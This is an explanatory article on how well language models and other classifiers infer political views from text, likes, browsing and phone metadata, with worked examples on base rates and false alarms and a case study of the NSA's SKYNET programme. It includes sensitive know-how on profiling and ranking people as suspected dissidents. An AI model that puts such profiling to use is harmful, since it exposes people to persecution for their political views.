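# How accurately language models infer unstated political beliefs from ordinary text

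## What is being inferred and how accuracy is measured

Political inference means estimating a person's political views from other information about them, such as the music they like, the places they go or the way they write. Advertisers and election campaigns have long done this with consumer records. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt it from ordinary text without special training, so anyone can try it by pasting text into a prompt. In some countries, people can lose their jobs or their freedom because of their political views, so it matters how often these guesses are right and for which people.

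Take an invented post from a car forum:

> Traded the truck for an EV last month. My brother-in-law still won't let it go, but I haven't paid for gas since and the dog has claimed the back seat.

The post does not mention politics, but a reader would still guess that the writer lives in North America (from "gas"), probably has a driveway where they can charge a car, and leans Democratic. The reader might also guess that the brother-in-law leans the other way. Any of these guesses could be wrong, since the writer may just have calculated the fuel costs. The writer's politics are an unstated belief, meaning a political view that the author does not declare in the text. They would be a concealed belief only if the writer were actively trying to hide them, and the post gives no hint either way.

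### Five targets

Party leaning is only one of the things a reader could try to infer about a writer, and researchers often conflate these different targets. Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Sentiment and position-taking analysis of parliamentary debates*, reviewed 61 studies and found that researchers often use party membership as a proxy for ideology. Two teams in their review sorted speakers by party, but one called the task "political ideology detection" and the other "party group prediction". Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, found that "ideology" in language technology can mean a side in a particular debate, a place between left and right, or a party. Judging what a model can do requires separating at least five targets.

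Party alignment is the easiest to check because many people will tell a pollster which party or camp they side with. But according to Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents*, 45% of US adults called themselves independents in 2025, against 27% for each of the two parties. Most independents said they leaned toward one party, but a tenth of all adults leaned toward neither, and a test that offers only "Republican" or "Democrat" has no right answer for them.

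People's positions on a left–right scale often, but not always, line up with their party. In the same Gallup data, 77% of Republicans called themselves conservative, but only 59% of Democrats called themselves liberal. Another 32% of Democrats called themselves moderate, and 8% conservative.

A view on one issue, which language researchers call a "stance", is narrower still. Daffara and colleagues distinguish a stance, which is always towards some person, policy, event or claim, from an ideology, which needs no such target. Knowing someone's ideology helps predict their stances, but only partly. In *A political spectrograph*, Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2025) had 508 Americans place themselves on a scale from −50 (most liberal) to 50 (most conservative) and then rate their agreement with ten policy positions. Self-placement accounted for just over 61% of the variance in people's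 average agreement. That is a strong relationship, but it is for the average of ten questions, and on some of them, such as global trade, answers varied rather little from left to right. Ellis and Stimson (2012), in *Conflicted Conservatism*, report that roughly one in three self-described US conservatives holds liberal views on both economic and cultural matters. A model could correctly label all of them conservative and still be wrong about most of their opinions.

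Private disapproval of a government differs from all of these because the person may have good reason to keep quiet. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) attributes the surprise of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe to the gap between private and public preferences. People who despised their governments hid it, which misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Such concealment makes it hard to establish the ground truth, the label against which a researcher checks a prediction, because someone who hides a view from the neighbours may well hide it from a survey too.

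Active dissent consists of actions such as organising, publishing, raising money and attending events. Many people who disapprove of a government never do any of these. A movement recruits from its sympathisers, but it still has to reach them, motivate them to act and get them past obstacles such as fear. "Dissident" applies to anyone whose opposition to those in power exposes them to punishment, which in a harsh enough state includes private doubters as well as organisers. Finding organisers is a different task from finding private doubters, because organisers leave traces that doubters do not, such as contacts and meetings, and may also take far more care over what they write. A model's accuracy at telling Democrats from Republicans does not measure how well it can find either group of dissidents.

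### Why a guess can work at all

The guess about the electric car works, when it does, because tastes, places, friendships and politics are correlated. DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015), in *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?*, used 22,572 pairwise correlations from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, and found that demographic differences alone could not explain most of the lifestyle gaps between liberals and conservatives. They propose that people befriend others like themselves (homophily) and pick up tastes and opinions from their friends. If slightly more liberals than conservatives like a band, liberals will hear it mostly from liberal friends and conservatives will hear it less, so the gap grows. In their computer simulations, this process turned very small initial affinities into stereotypes. Mutz and Rao (2018), in *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, found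 in a representative national survey that liberals do drink more lattes.

Besides friendship, *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points to geography and accidents of early history as reasons that tastes and political views can correlate. A rural county can favour both pickup trucks and Republican candidates without either preference causing the other. The cause hardly matters for prediction, as long as the correlation holds.

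Language models learn these patterns as a by-product of training to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. People in that text mention their cars and music alongside their politics, so predicting it better requires some knowledge of which tastes and political views tend to occur together. A language model needs only a prompt to make these inferences, whereas older classifiers needed a researcher to collect thousands of labelled examples first. Lee and colleagues, who tested this on posts from Debate.org and Reddit, name Tesla and Taylor Swift among the references that have acquired political associations. These associations can change. Text about Tesla from before 2024, when its chief executive Elon Musk campaigned for Donald Trump, probably carries different associations from text written since, and a model trained mostly on the older text would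 base its guesses on the older associations.

### Inference and memorisation

A model can also be right because it has already seen the answer. In the strict sense, memorisation means that a model repeats a passage of its training data word for word, usually after a prompt that contains the beginning of the passage. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) distinguish this from inference. Memorisation can expose only what was in the training data, whereas inference works on any text given to the model, including a new message from someone with no public presence. In their example, a commenter complains about waiting at a nasty intersection for "a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, named Melbourne, which it could infer without any stored information about the commenter because drivers commonly make hook turns there.

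Researchers often test models on old public forum archives, so a model may have trained on the very posts in the test, or on another page where the same user states their party. Part of the score would then come from recall rather than inference and would not carry over to strangers. Staab and colleagues checked their Reddit comments, which dated from 2012 to early 2016, for memorised passages and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. Such a check is good at catching verbatim recall but could easily miss a vaguer association between a username and a set of opinions. The safest test material is text by people who are not public figures, written after the model's training data ends and stripped of names. Without it some doubt remains, because developers seldom disclose what they trained on. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their own experiments.

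### The measures, on 100 invented people

Suppose a model reads posts by 100 people, 50 of whom identify as Republicans and 50 as Democrats. The base rate of Republicans, meaning their share of the group, is therefore 50%. The model gives each person a score from 1 to 5, and each score corresponds to a stated probability that the person is a Republican.

| Score | Stated chance of being Republican | Republicans | Democrats | Actual share Republican |
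|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3 | 22 | 12% |
| 2 | 30% | 4 | 13 | 24% |
| 3 | 50% | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 14 | 5 | 74% |
| 5 | 90% | 21 | 2 | 91% |
| All | | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn scores into decisions. If the model flags everyone who scores 4 or 5 as Republican, it correctly flags 35 of the 50 Republicans and wrongly flags 7 of the 50 Democrats.

Accuracy is the share of all people whom the model classifies correctly, here 35 plus 43 out of 100, or 78%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom the model flags, here 35 of the 50 Republicans, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the model flags, here 7 of the 50 Democrats, or 14%. Specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate, or 86%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait, here 35 of 42, or 83%. Precision depends heavily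 on the even split between the two groups and falls sharply when the trait is rare.

Dividing sensitivity by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, 70/14 = 5. A flag multiplies the odds that a person is a Republican by five. The odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 5 to 1, which is the same 83% probability as before.

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines precision *P* and sensitivity *S* as 2*PS*/(*P* + *S*), which is low if either of them is low. For the Republicans, F1 is 0.76. For the Democrats, treating "unflagged" as the model's guess of Democrat, precision is 43/58 and sensitivity 43/50, so F1 is 0.80. Macro F1 is therefore 0.78, which matches the accuracy here because the groups are equal and the errors fairly even. In a group of 90 Democrats and 10 Republicans, a model that answered "Democrat" every time would have an accuracy of 90%,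 which *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) rightly calls meaningless in such a case. Its macro F1 would be 0.47, because the F1 for Republicans is zero. Coin-flipping on two equal groups gives a macro F1 of about 0.5, so the baseline for balanced tests is 0.5 rather than zero.

All of these figures depend on the cut-off. If the model also flagged everyone with a 3, sensitivity would rise to 86% and the false positive rate to 30%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off, and AUC is the area under that curve. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains that AUC is also the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with the trait above a randomly chosen person without it, with a tie counting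 as half.

The table allows 50 × 50 = 2,500 such pairs. Each Republican with a 5 outranks 48 Democrats and ties with 2, which is worth 49 points. Each Republican with a 4 earns 45.5, and those with a 3, a 2 and a 1 earn 39, 28.5 and 11. The sum is

21 × 49 + 14 × 45.5 + 8 × 39 + 4 × 28.5 + 3 × 11 = 2,125,

and 2,125 divided by 2,500 is 0.85.

So this model has an AUC of 0.85, but no cut-off lets it classify more than 78 of the 100 people correctly. The pairwise task that AUC measures is easier because it guarantees that exactly one of the two people is a Republican. There is no such guarantee when judging people one at a time. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 109 brain scans from 1 to 5 with an AUC of 0.893, but by their counts the best cut-off gets 89 scans right, or 82%. In a lopsided group, accuracy can instead be higher than AUC, since a model with no skill can reach high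 accuracy by always naming the larger class. There is no general rule for converting one number into the other.

*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) points out that researchers use "accuracy" both for the share of cases classified correctly and for predictive strength of any kind, including AUC. A headline that calls a model "85% accurate" could therefore mean that it classified 85% of cases correctly, or it could refer to another measure, such as an AUC of 0.85.

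Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which can be checked by comparing the table's second and last columns. The invented model is well calibrated. For example, 91% of the people in the group it gives a 90% chance are Republicans. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the model instead stated chances of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 99%, its AUC would still be 0.85, but it would give a 60% chance to a group in which 12% are Republicans. Anyone who acts on the stated chance, such as a police analyst with a list of names, would then be relying on a badly inflated number.

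### Kinds of evidence

Research on likes, browsing records and photographs can show how much of a person's politics can be inferred from behaviour, though most of it used purpose-built statistical models. Older text classifiers are useful mainly for showing how well a method built on politically vocal users works on ordinary ones. Experiments with language models on everyday posts come closest to measuring the ability itself, though mostly for party alignment and among people willing to signal a side. Comparing the models with simple demographic guesses helps to show how much of their accuracy comes from age, race or region. Studies of people who hide their views are more directly relevant to dissidents, but it is harder to establish what those people actually believe. Reports of government use can show that an agency has tried something of this kind, but seldom how often the system was right.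 Misuse tests by AI developers can record whether a model refuses to profile someone, without measuring how accurately it would do so if it agreed.

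## Why rare beliefs produce mostly false alarms

The hypothetical model that identified Republicans had a precision of 83% in a group that was half Republican. Someone hunting for dissidents may be looking for one person in a hundred, or one in a thousand. In such a population, the same model could be wrong about nearly everyone it flags, even if its sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same.

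### Bayes' rule in odds form

Take *N* people, a share *π* of whom have the trait, so that *π* is the base rate. A classifier with sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *q* flags *Nπs* people correctly and *N*(1 − *π*)*q* people wrongly. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a flagged person has the trait:

odds after a flag = *π*/(1 − *π*) × *s*/*q*

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, where the first factor is the odds before the flag and the second is the likelihood ratio. Dividing the resulting odds by one plus those odds converts them to a probability, which is the precision.

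Now take a classifier with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80. Its false positive rate is 0.20, so its likelihood ratio is 4, and on a balanced test it would classify 80% of people correctly. Applied to a million people, it does this:

| Base rate | People with the trait | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 80% |
| 30% | 300,000 | 240,000 | 140,000 | 63% |
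| 10% | 100,000 | 80,000 | 180,000 | 31% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 198,000 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 800 | 199,800 | 0.4% |

Accuracy is 80% in every row. In the last row, the classifier finds 800 of the 1,000 targets and wrongly flags about 250 people for each one it finds.

Which row applies depends on the target. Private disapproval of a government may be common, though surveys can estimate it only roughly because people who disapprove have reason to lie. If three people in ten disapprove, most flags are correct. Organisers are likely to be far rarer, so the bottom rows apply to them. Every row assumes that the classifier separates dissidents from everyone else as well as it separated the two groups in its test, which is optimistic if the test was about party affiliation.

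People tend to misjudge how many positive results are false, even when they have all the numbers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of mammograms with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 1% of women have breast cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it, but physicians asked for this figure often give the sensitivity instead. Courts and legislators also struggle with this, according to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), which discusses the European Union's screening of airline passengers.

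For half of the flags in the bottom row to be correct, the odds after a flag must be 1 to 1. They start at 1 to 999, so the likelihood ratio must be 999. If sensitivity stays at 0.80, the false positive rate must fall to 0.80/999, or about 0.08%, which means a specificity of about 99.92%. The classifier would have to make about 1/250 as many false alarms as it does now.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) works out the same requirement for the tools that US courts use to predict violent crime by defendants awaiting trial. For half of the flags to be correct, the likelihood ratio must be at least 9 at a base rate of 10%, and at least 99 at a base rate of 1%. For nine in ten flags to be correct at the 1% base rate, it must be at least 891. Published evaluations suggest that the courts' tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. The requirement applies to any method of flagging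 people, including human judgement, so a better language model can meet it only by having a higher likelihood ratio.

Recalibration does not solve this problem. A model tuned on two equal groups would give a flagged person an 80% chance of being a target, when in the bottom row the chance is 0.4%. An engineer can correct the stated chance, but Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps people in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each cut-off unchanged. The operator would then have an accurate probability but the same list of names. Someone who pastes a post into a chatbot and asks whether its author is a dissident may not mention a base rate, and the answer then depends on the rate the model implicitly assumes.

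### Taking only the top of the list

No sensible operator would act on 200,600 flags. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) describes the search for rare targets, including "politically undesired persons", as a two-step process. The first step flags many people so as to miss few targets, and the second shortens the list, because a list of 200,000 suspects is useless. If the model gives each person a score, the operator can easily shorten the list by ranking everyone and starting at the top. This is a good objection to the table above, which uses a fixed cut-off that suits a balanced test.

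The strength of this reply depends on how the scores are distributed. The usual assumption is that scores for targets and non-targets follow normal distributions, or bell curves, of the same width, with a higher average for targets. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80, the two averages are 1.68 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.88.

If the operator raises the cut-off until only 0.1% of non-targets score above it, the cut-off is 3.09 standard deviations above the average non-target score and 1.41 above the average target score. About 8% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.41 standard deviations above its mean, so in the population of a million the list contains about 80 targets and 999 other people. Precision is 7.4%, roughly 74 times better than picking names at random. The 100 highest-scoring people would include about 18 targets.

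That could be useful to a security service with enough staff to investigate a thousand people, even though it misses 920 of the 1,000 targets. Whether 999 wrong names are too many depends on how much a mistake harms the operator, and some operators care little about innocent people.

But the figure of 80 depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curves. The three cases below all have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 at the original cut-off and a false positive rate of 0.1% at the new one.

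| Assumed scores | Targets found | Names on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal widths | 80 | 1,079 | 7.4% |
| Logistic, equal widths | 16 | 1,015 | 1.6% |
| Normal, targets' curve 25% wider | 169 | 1,168 | 14.5% |

A logistic curve looks much like a normal one but has heavier tails, so extreme scores are more common. With logistic scores, the likelihood ratio never exceeds 16, so precision stays below 1.6% however short the operator makes the list. With normal scores, precision keeps rising as the list gets shorter. The second and third cases both have 80% accuracy on a balanced test, so a researcher who reported only that figure would hide a tenfold difference in the number of targets found.

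An ordinary test cannot show which case is closest to the truth. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a test with 500 non-targets should produce half a false alarm on average, which is too few to estimate the rate reliably. The non-targets who score high enough to be flagged are also unlikely to be a random sample of non-targets. They would include journalists, students of politics and others who write a lot about the government for their own reasons. A test that leaves these people out will understate the share of false alarms among the highest-ranked people.

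Coarse scores also create ties at the top of the ranking. The invented Republican model had only five possible scores, and 4% of Democrats got the highest. If 4% of non-targets got the top score in a population of a million, about 40,000 of them would tie for first place, and the operator would have no way to choose among them. A language model that answers in round percentages could easily have this problem. Ranking a whole population requires a finer score, such as the probability the model assigns to the word "yes", and that score must still help separate targets from non-targets among the people who score highest.

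### Why a hundred posts are not a hundred clues

The operator could also collect more evidence about each person. If each new piece were independent of the others, their likelihood ratios would multiply, and even a weak classifier could find almost anyone with a long posting history. Five posts with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would have a combined ratio of 4⁵, or 1,024, which would give a precision of just over 50% at a base rate of 0.1%. Flagging only people whose five posts all tested positive would catch 328 of the 1,000 targets and about 320 other people.

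The multiplication is valid only if the scores of an author's posts are independent of one another, both among people with the trait and among people without it. They seldom are. For example, a truck driver in a neglected province might post about potholes, a closed clinic and the price of diesel without opposing the government. A model that mistakes the first post for a sign of opposition will probably make the same mistake with the other two, because all three reflect where the driver lives. The second and third flags therefore add little evidence to the first, and running the same model again on the same post adds even less.

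A standard formula shows how quickly the gain runs out. If any two posts by the same author have scores with a correlation of *r* among people alike on the trait, then the average score of *n* posts is worth as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent posts. With *r* at 0.5, twenty posts are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of posts can be worth more than two. In the equal-width normal case with a false positive rate of 0.1%, reading twenty such posts instead of one would raise the number of targets found from 80 to about 220. Twenty independent posts would find practically all 1,000. The true correlation will differ between authors and subjects, and 0.5 is only an illustration. More text does help, in other words, but by much less than the multiplication suggests.

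Other kinds of evidence, such as a record of who attended a meeting, should overlap less with what a person writes, but they will not be fully independent of it. If DellaPosta and colleagues are right that people pick up tastes and opinions from their friends, a list of someone's friends gives some of the same information as their posts.

A long posting history also offers more chances for coincidence. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited and purchases made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one of them. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches at least 15 of the 1,000, the chance is 0.0226%, and a city of a million innocent people produces about 226 false alerts. Someone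 who reads ten years of posts looking for anything suspicious is also counting any match, not checking for signs chosen in advance.

Although 226 false alerts is a small number, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how many dissidents the rule catches. A rule that caught 800 dissidents and produced 226 false alerts would have a precision of 78%. If the city had only ten dissidents, even a rule that caught all of them would be wrong in 226 of its 236 flags. Pollanen's calculation covers only false alerts, not how many real targets such a rule would catch. It also starts by treating the attributes as independent. Correlated attributes provide fewer effective clues than the raw count of 1,000 implies, so counting matches overstates the evidence.

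Shared causes also concentrate the errors in particular groups. Suppose the 20% false positive rate is an average of 40% in the truck driver's province, where a fifth of the population lives, and 15% everywhere else. Then 40% of the false alarms would come from that province. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen uses a simplified model to prove a related result about heavily policed groups. When surveillance leaves more "risk markers" on the innocent members of one group, a tool that counts these markers has a lower maximum precision for that group, even if both groups offend at the same rate.

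### SKYNET

Outsiders can check the figures from one search of this kind, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme called SKYNET that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. It used phone metadata, meaning records of calls and locations without the content of the calls, so it did not analyse text, and it did not try to infer political beliefs. But its targets were very rare and were trying to hide. The Intercept (2015) revealed the programme by publishing slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden had leaked.

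In the slides, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation also hosts as NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), analysts describe scoring about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They had the phones of seven known couriers and 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. They set aside each courier's phone in turn, trained a classifier to distinguish the other six from the random phones, and tested whether it could find the seventh.

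The analysts' first, simpler method did reasonably well in early experiments, with equal miss and false alarm rates of 10 to 20%. It did much worse when they compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region. They then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They also added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The table gives the random forest's results at a cut-off that missed half of the known couriers. The third column multiplies the false alarm rate by 55 million. The last two count phones that were already "tasked", which according to The Intercept means under surveillance.

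| Training data | False alarm rate | False alarms in 55 million | Tasked phones in top 500 | Tasked phones in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Known couriers and added numbers | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 | 6 |
| Expected by chance | – | – | 0.64 | 0.13 |

*Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017) remarks that a false-positive rate of 0.008% would be exceptionally good for a spam filter. At that rate, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.00008, or 6,250, compared with 4 for the classifier in the worked example. But couriers are much rarer than spam. The slides contain no estimate of how many there were. If there were 100, the better classifier would flag 50 of their phones and 4,400 others, for a precision of about 1%. There would have to be 8,800 couriers for half of the flags to be correct.

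The analysts checked the top of the list, as the ranking argument recommends. They found six tasked phones in the top 100, which is 46 times as many as chance would produce. That is some evidence that the ranking worked, but a tasked phone is one whose owner the NSA already suspected of something, and the owner need not have been a courier. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". It is also unclear whether the analysts removed the added training numbers before counting. If they did not, the six may include phones that the classifier had trained on.

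The dispute over validation began in February 2016, when the technology site Ars Technica published criticism by Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes Ball as saying that if the NSA trained and tested on the same records, "their assessment of the fit is completely bullshit", and adds that the agency did not appear to have tested the system on new data. The slides contradict this for the couriers: as Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* explains, the classifier was trained on six couriers and had to find the seventh. The criticism may still hold for the ordinary phones, because the slides mention the same 100,000 random phones for both training and testing and don't describe any split. A random forest can fit its training examples very closely,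 so a false alarm rate measured on them would be too low.

Ball's other objections still hold. Ball told SC Magazine that the random forest is a good algorithm but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative. The estimate that half of couriers are missed is based on only seven people, so the true miss rate could be almost anything between 10 and 90%. The agency had also already identified these seven, perhaps because they were careless or followed a familiar routine. Couriers who had escaped notice may have used their phones quite differently.

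Adding more examples does not necessarily solve this. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, point out that authorities can label someone a terrorist only after identifying them, which keeps the training data small. They also note that adding names from watch lists would teach an algorithm the lists' mistakes. The numbers that the NSA took from reports about couriers carry a similar risk. The fall from 0.18% to 0.008% may have happened partly because the algorithm got better at recognizing couriers and partly because it learned whom the NSA already suspected.

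Nobody outside the agency knows what it did with the scores. A second set of slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015), lists the courier models among several kinds of analysis and mentions a "human in the loop" to review travel reports. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* describes it as unlikely that the programme alone selected targets for drone strikes, and more likely that it was one source among several. The 99,000 false alarms therefore can't be treated as a count of people harmed. Anwar and Klonowska (2025), in *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects*, found little credible information since 2016 about whether the programme continued.

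The best-known name in the slides is Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. His phone had the highest score among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, though not necessarily among all 55 million, despite what some accounts say. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept. It also includes a watch list number, so the government probably suspected him before he was scored. If his denial is true, the NSA, going by its own records, would have counted a false alarm as a success.

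about:intel's *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies?* argues that the high score was no inaccuracy, because a reporter who covers al-Qaeda and a courier who works for it both travel a lot and communicate carefully. On that view the classifier correctly measured how courier-like the phone's behaviour was, and a stricter cut-off would have removed many ordinary people from the list before it removed Zaidan. A model that searches posts for dissidents could rank reporters and scholars who write about dissent near the top for the same reason.

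## Predictions from likes, browsing, metadata and faces

The NSA had only seven known couriers on whom to test its classifier, but researchers who predict ordinary party politics can ask thousands of volunteers for their views and compare the answers with the same people's likes, browsing or faces. Most of this work predates the use of language models. Its scores range from very good to barely better than guessing, and the reasons for that range matter when interpreting newer scores.

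### Facebook likes

The best-known result uses Facebook "likes", which people click to endorse a page, a band or a friend's photo. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used the likes of 58,466 US volunteers, collected through a Facebook application called myPersonality. The volunteers had a mean of 170 likes each and a median of 68.

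Together, the volunteers had liked more than nine million different things, most of which had only one or a few likes. The researchers dropped anything with fewer than 20 likes, which left 55,814 items. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, entering a 1 if the user had liked the item and a 0 if not.

The researchers compressed this table with singular value decomposition, which merges columns that tend to go together, such as pages with many of the same fans, into a smaller number of combined columns. They kept the 100 combined columns that accounted for the most variance, so 100 numbers described each user instead of 55,814. Together, these columns accounted for only 28% of the variance in the table. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate from the 100 numbers the probability that a user was a Democrat. They fitted the regression on nine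 tenths of the users, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on everyone.

The AUC for telling Democrats from Republicans was 0.85, slightly below the 0.88 of the classifier in the worked example on rare beliefs. The "85% of cases" in the paper's abstract refers to pairs of one Democrat and one Republican that the model ranked correctly, not to individual users. If each party's scores followed a bell curve of the same width, the model would classify about 77% of people correctly in an evenly split group.

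Predictions of gender, age and openness to experience, a personality trait, improved with more likes. The researchers took 500 users with at least 300 likes each and made predictions from random subsets of 1 to 300 likes. Even predictions from a single like were better than chance, and each additional like helped less than the one before. The paper doesn't report this analysis for politics, so it doesn't show how many likes it takes to predict someone's party. Political predictions probably follow a similar pattern, since the information in likes overlaps much as it does in posts.

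The bigger problem is that the model was tested only on people who had stated a party on Facebook. The researchers took party labels from the "political views" field on profiles, where users could type whatever they wanted, and kept only people who had typed some version of "Democrat" or "Republican". This gave them labels for 9,752 users, about one in six. Anyone who left the field blank is missing, including anyone who did so to keep their politics private. Kosinski and colleagues warn that people who declare their views may like different things from people who don't, so the score may be too high.

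Many of the most predictive likes were also openly political. For Republicans they included George W. Bush, Rush Limbaugh and a page called "Positively Republican", and for Democrats they included Joe Biden and "Being Liberal". Someone who writes "Republican" on their profile and likes "Positively Republican" has stated their politics in both places. For sexual orientation, the researchers report that fewer than 5% of users labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so those predictions had to rely on weaker hints, such as liking Britney Spears. They give no such figure for politics. Some indirect likes did help predict party (fans of Hello Kitty were more likely to be Democrats), but it is unclear how much of the 0.85 came from these and how much from openly political likes.

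### Likes for politicians in Denmark

Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2017), in *Parsimonious data*, deliberately used only openly political likes. They surveyed a representative sample of 3,050 people in Denmark about how they would vote, and 1,216 of them shared their Facebook identity. Of these, 659 had liked a post by a Danish party or politician since January 2015 and intended to vote for one of the nine parties in parliament. The researchers predicted each person's intended vote from those likes and compared these predictions with ones based on survey questions about demographics, values and political issues.

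| Information used | Correct party out of nine | Correct side, left or right |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers (19 features) | 35.8% | 80.3% |
| Most recent political like | 43.9% | 81.3% |
| All political likes | 60.9% | 90.1% |
| All political likes, people with seven or more | 70.8% | 96% |

Random guessing among nine parties would be right 11% of the time. Adding the survey answers to the full history of likes raised accuracy only to 62.0%, an increase within the margin of error. The last row leaves out 191 of the 659 people, so part of its improvement comes from excluding harder cases. For the 153 people who had at least seven political likes and had given at least 80% of them to one party, guessing that party was right 91% of the time.

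That method predicts votes well for people who publicly support politicians. But only about 1.3 million Danes, or 23% of the population, had liked a political post in the two years studied, and the method cannot classify the rest. In a country where supporting the opposition is dangerous, people hiding their support for it would mostly avoid liking political posts, or would like the government's posts as cover.

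Both Facebook studies also relied on data that outsiders can mostly no longer get. In 2013 likes were public by default, and in 2017 researchers could still collect the names of people who had liked a politician's post. Facebook restricted this kind of access in 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of users. Facebook still has the data, and a government could get it by compelling the company to hand it over, if it had the power to do so.

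### Browsing and apps in Germany

Browsing is closer to the kind of trace an unstated belief might leave, because people mostly read websites in private. In *Predicting Voting Behavior Using Digital Trace Data*, Bach, Kern and colleagues (2019) studied 1,991 members of a German online panel who let a company record the websites they visited and the apps they opened for four months around the 2017 federal election. They then reported whether and how they had voted. The panel was not a random sample, but quotas for age, gender and education were meant to make it roughly resemble the electorate.

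The researchers turned these records into 11,999 variables, most of which measured the time someone had spent on a particular site or app. One set covered about 80 news sites and blogs that they considered populist, propagandistic or fake. They used gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each meant to correct the errors of the trees before it. They trained the models on three quarters of the panel and tested them on the other quarter.

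The researchers expected voters for the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a right-wing populist party, and for the Greens to be the easiest to recognise. Browsing and app use alone gave an AUC of 0.58 for the AfD and 0.69 for the Greens. Demographic answers from the survey did about as well, at 0.58 and 0.68. The best combinations of the two kinds of data reached 0.66 and 0.71. The test group had only about 49 AfD voters, so the AfD figures have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 in either direction, and the differences between them may be noise.

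The reported rates for the AfD model imply that it correctly flagged 14 of those 49 voters and wrongly flagged 40 of the 329 people who had voted for someone else. Its likelihood ratio was therefore 2.3, and 26% of its flags were correct, twice the 13% base rate. Its accuracy was 80%, while a model that never flagged anyone would have scored 87%. With the same likelihood ratio and a base rate of 0.1%, about one flag in 400 would be correct.

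Bach and colleagues could use the same browsing records to predict whether someone was male with an AUC of 0.86 and whether someone was under 25 with an AUC of 0.87, but their predictions of votes were much less accurate. A larger training set might have helped, since theirs had only about 1,500 people. Full web addresses might also have helped, because they would have shown which articles people read. The researchers acknowledge that a company such as Google, with more data and resources, could probably do better.

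In a later German study, *Predicting political attitudes from web tracking data*, Kirkizh, Ulloa and colleagues (2024) linked more than 19 million website visits by 1,003 people to their survey answers about immigration, democracy, populism, trust and issues such as climate. They too found that browsing predicted political attitudes only to a limited extent.

### Why the scores differ

Part of the gap between 0.85 in the United States and 0.58 in Germany exists because the models had different tasks. The US model had to separate two opposing camps, while the German model had to separate AfD voters from everyone else who voted, including conservatives who may read many of the same sites. The choice of categories also matters in the Danish results, where the same people and likes gave 61% accuracy for nine parties and 90% for left and right.

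Accuracy also depends on how openly political the evidence is. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that a person's most recent like for a politician distinguishes left from right with an AUC of 0.80, close to the 0.85 that the US researchers got from a long list of mixed likes. The comparison is rough because the countries and tasks differ, but it suggests that likes for a few political pages could account for much of the US score.

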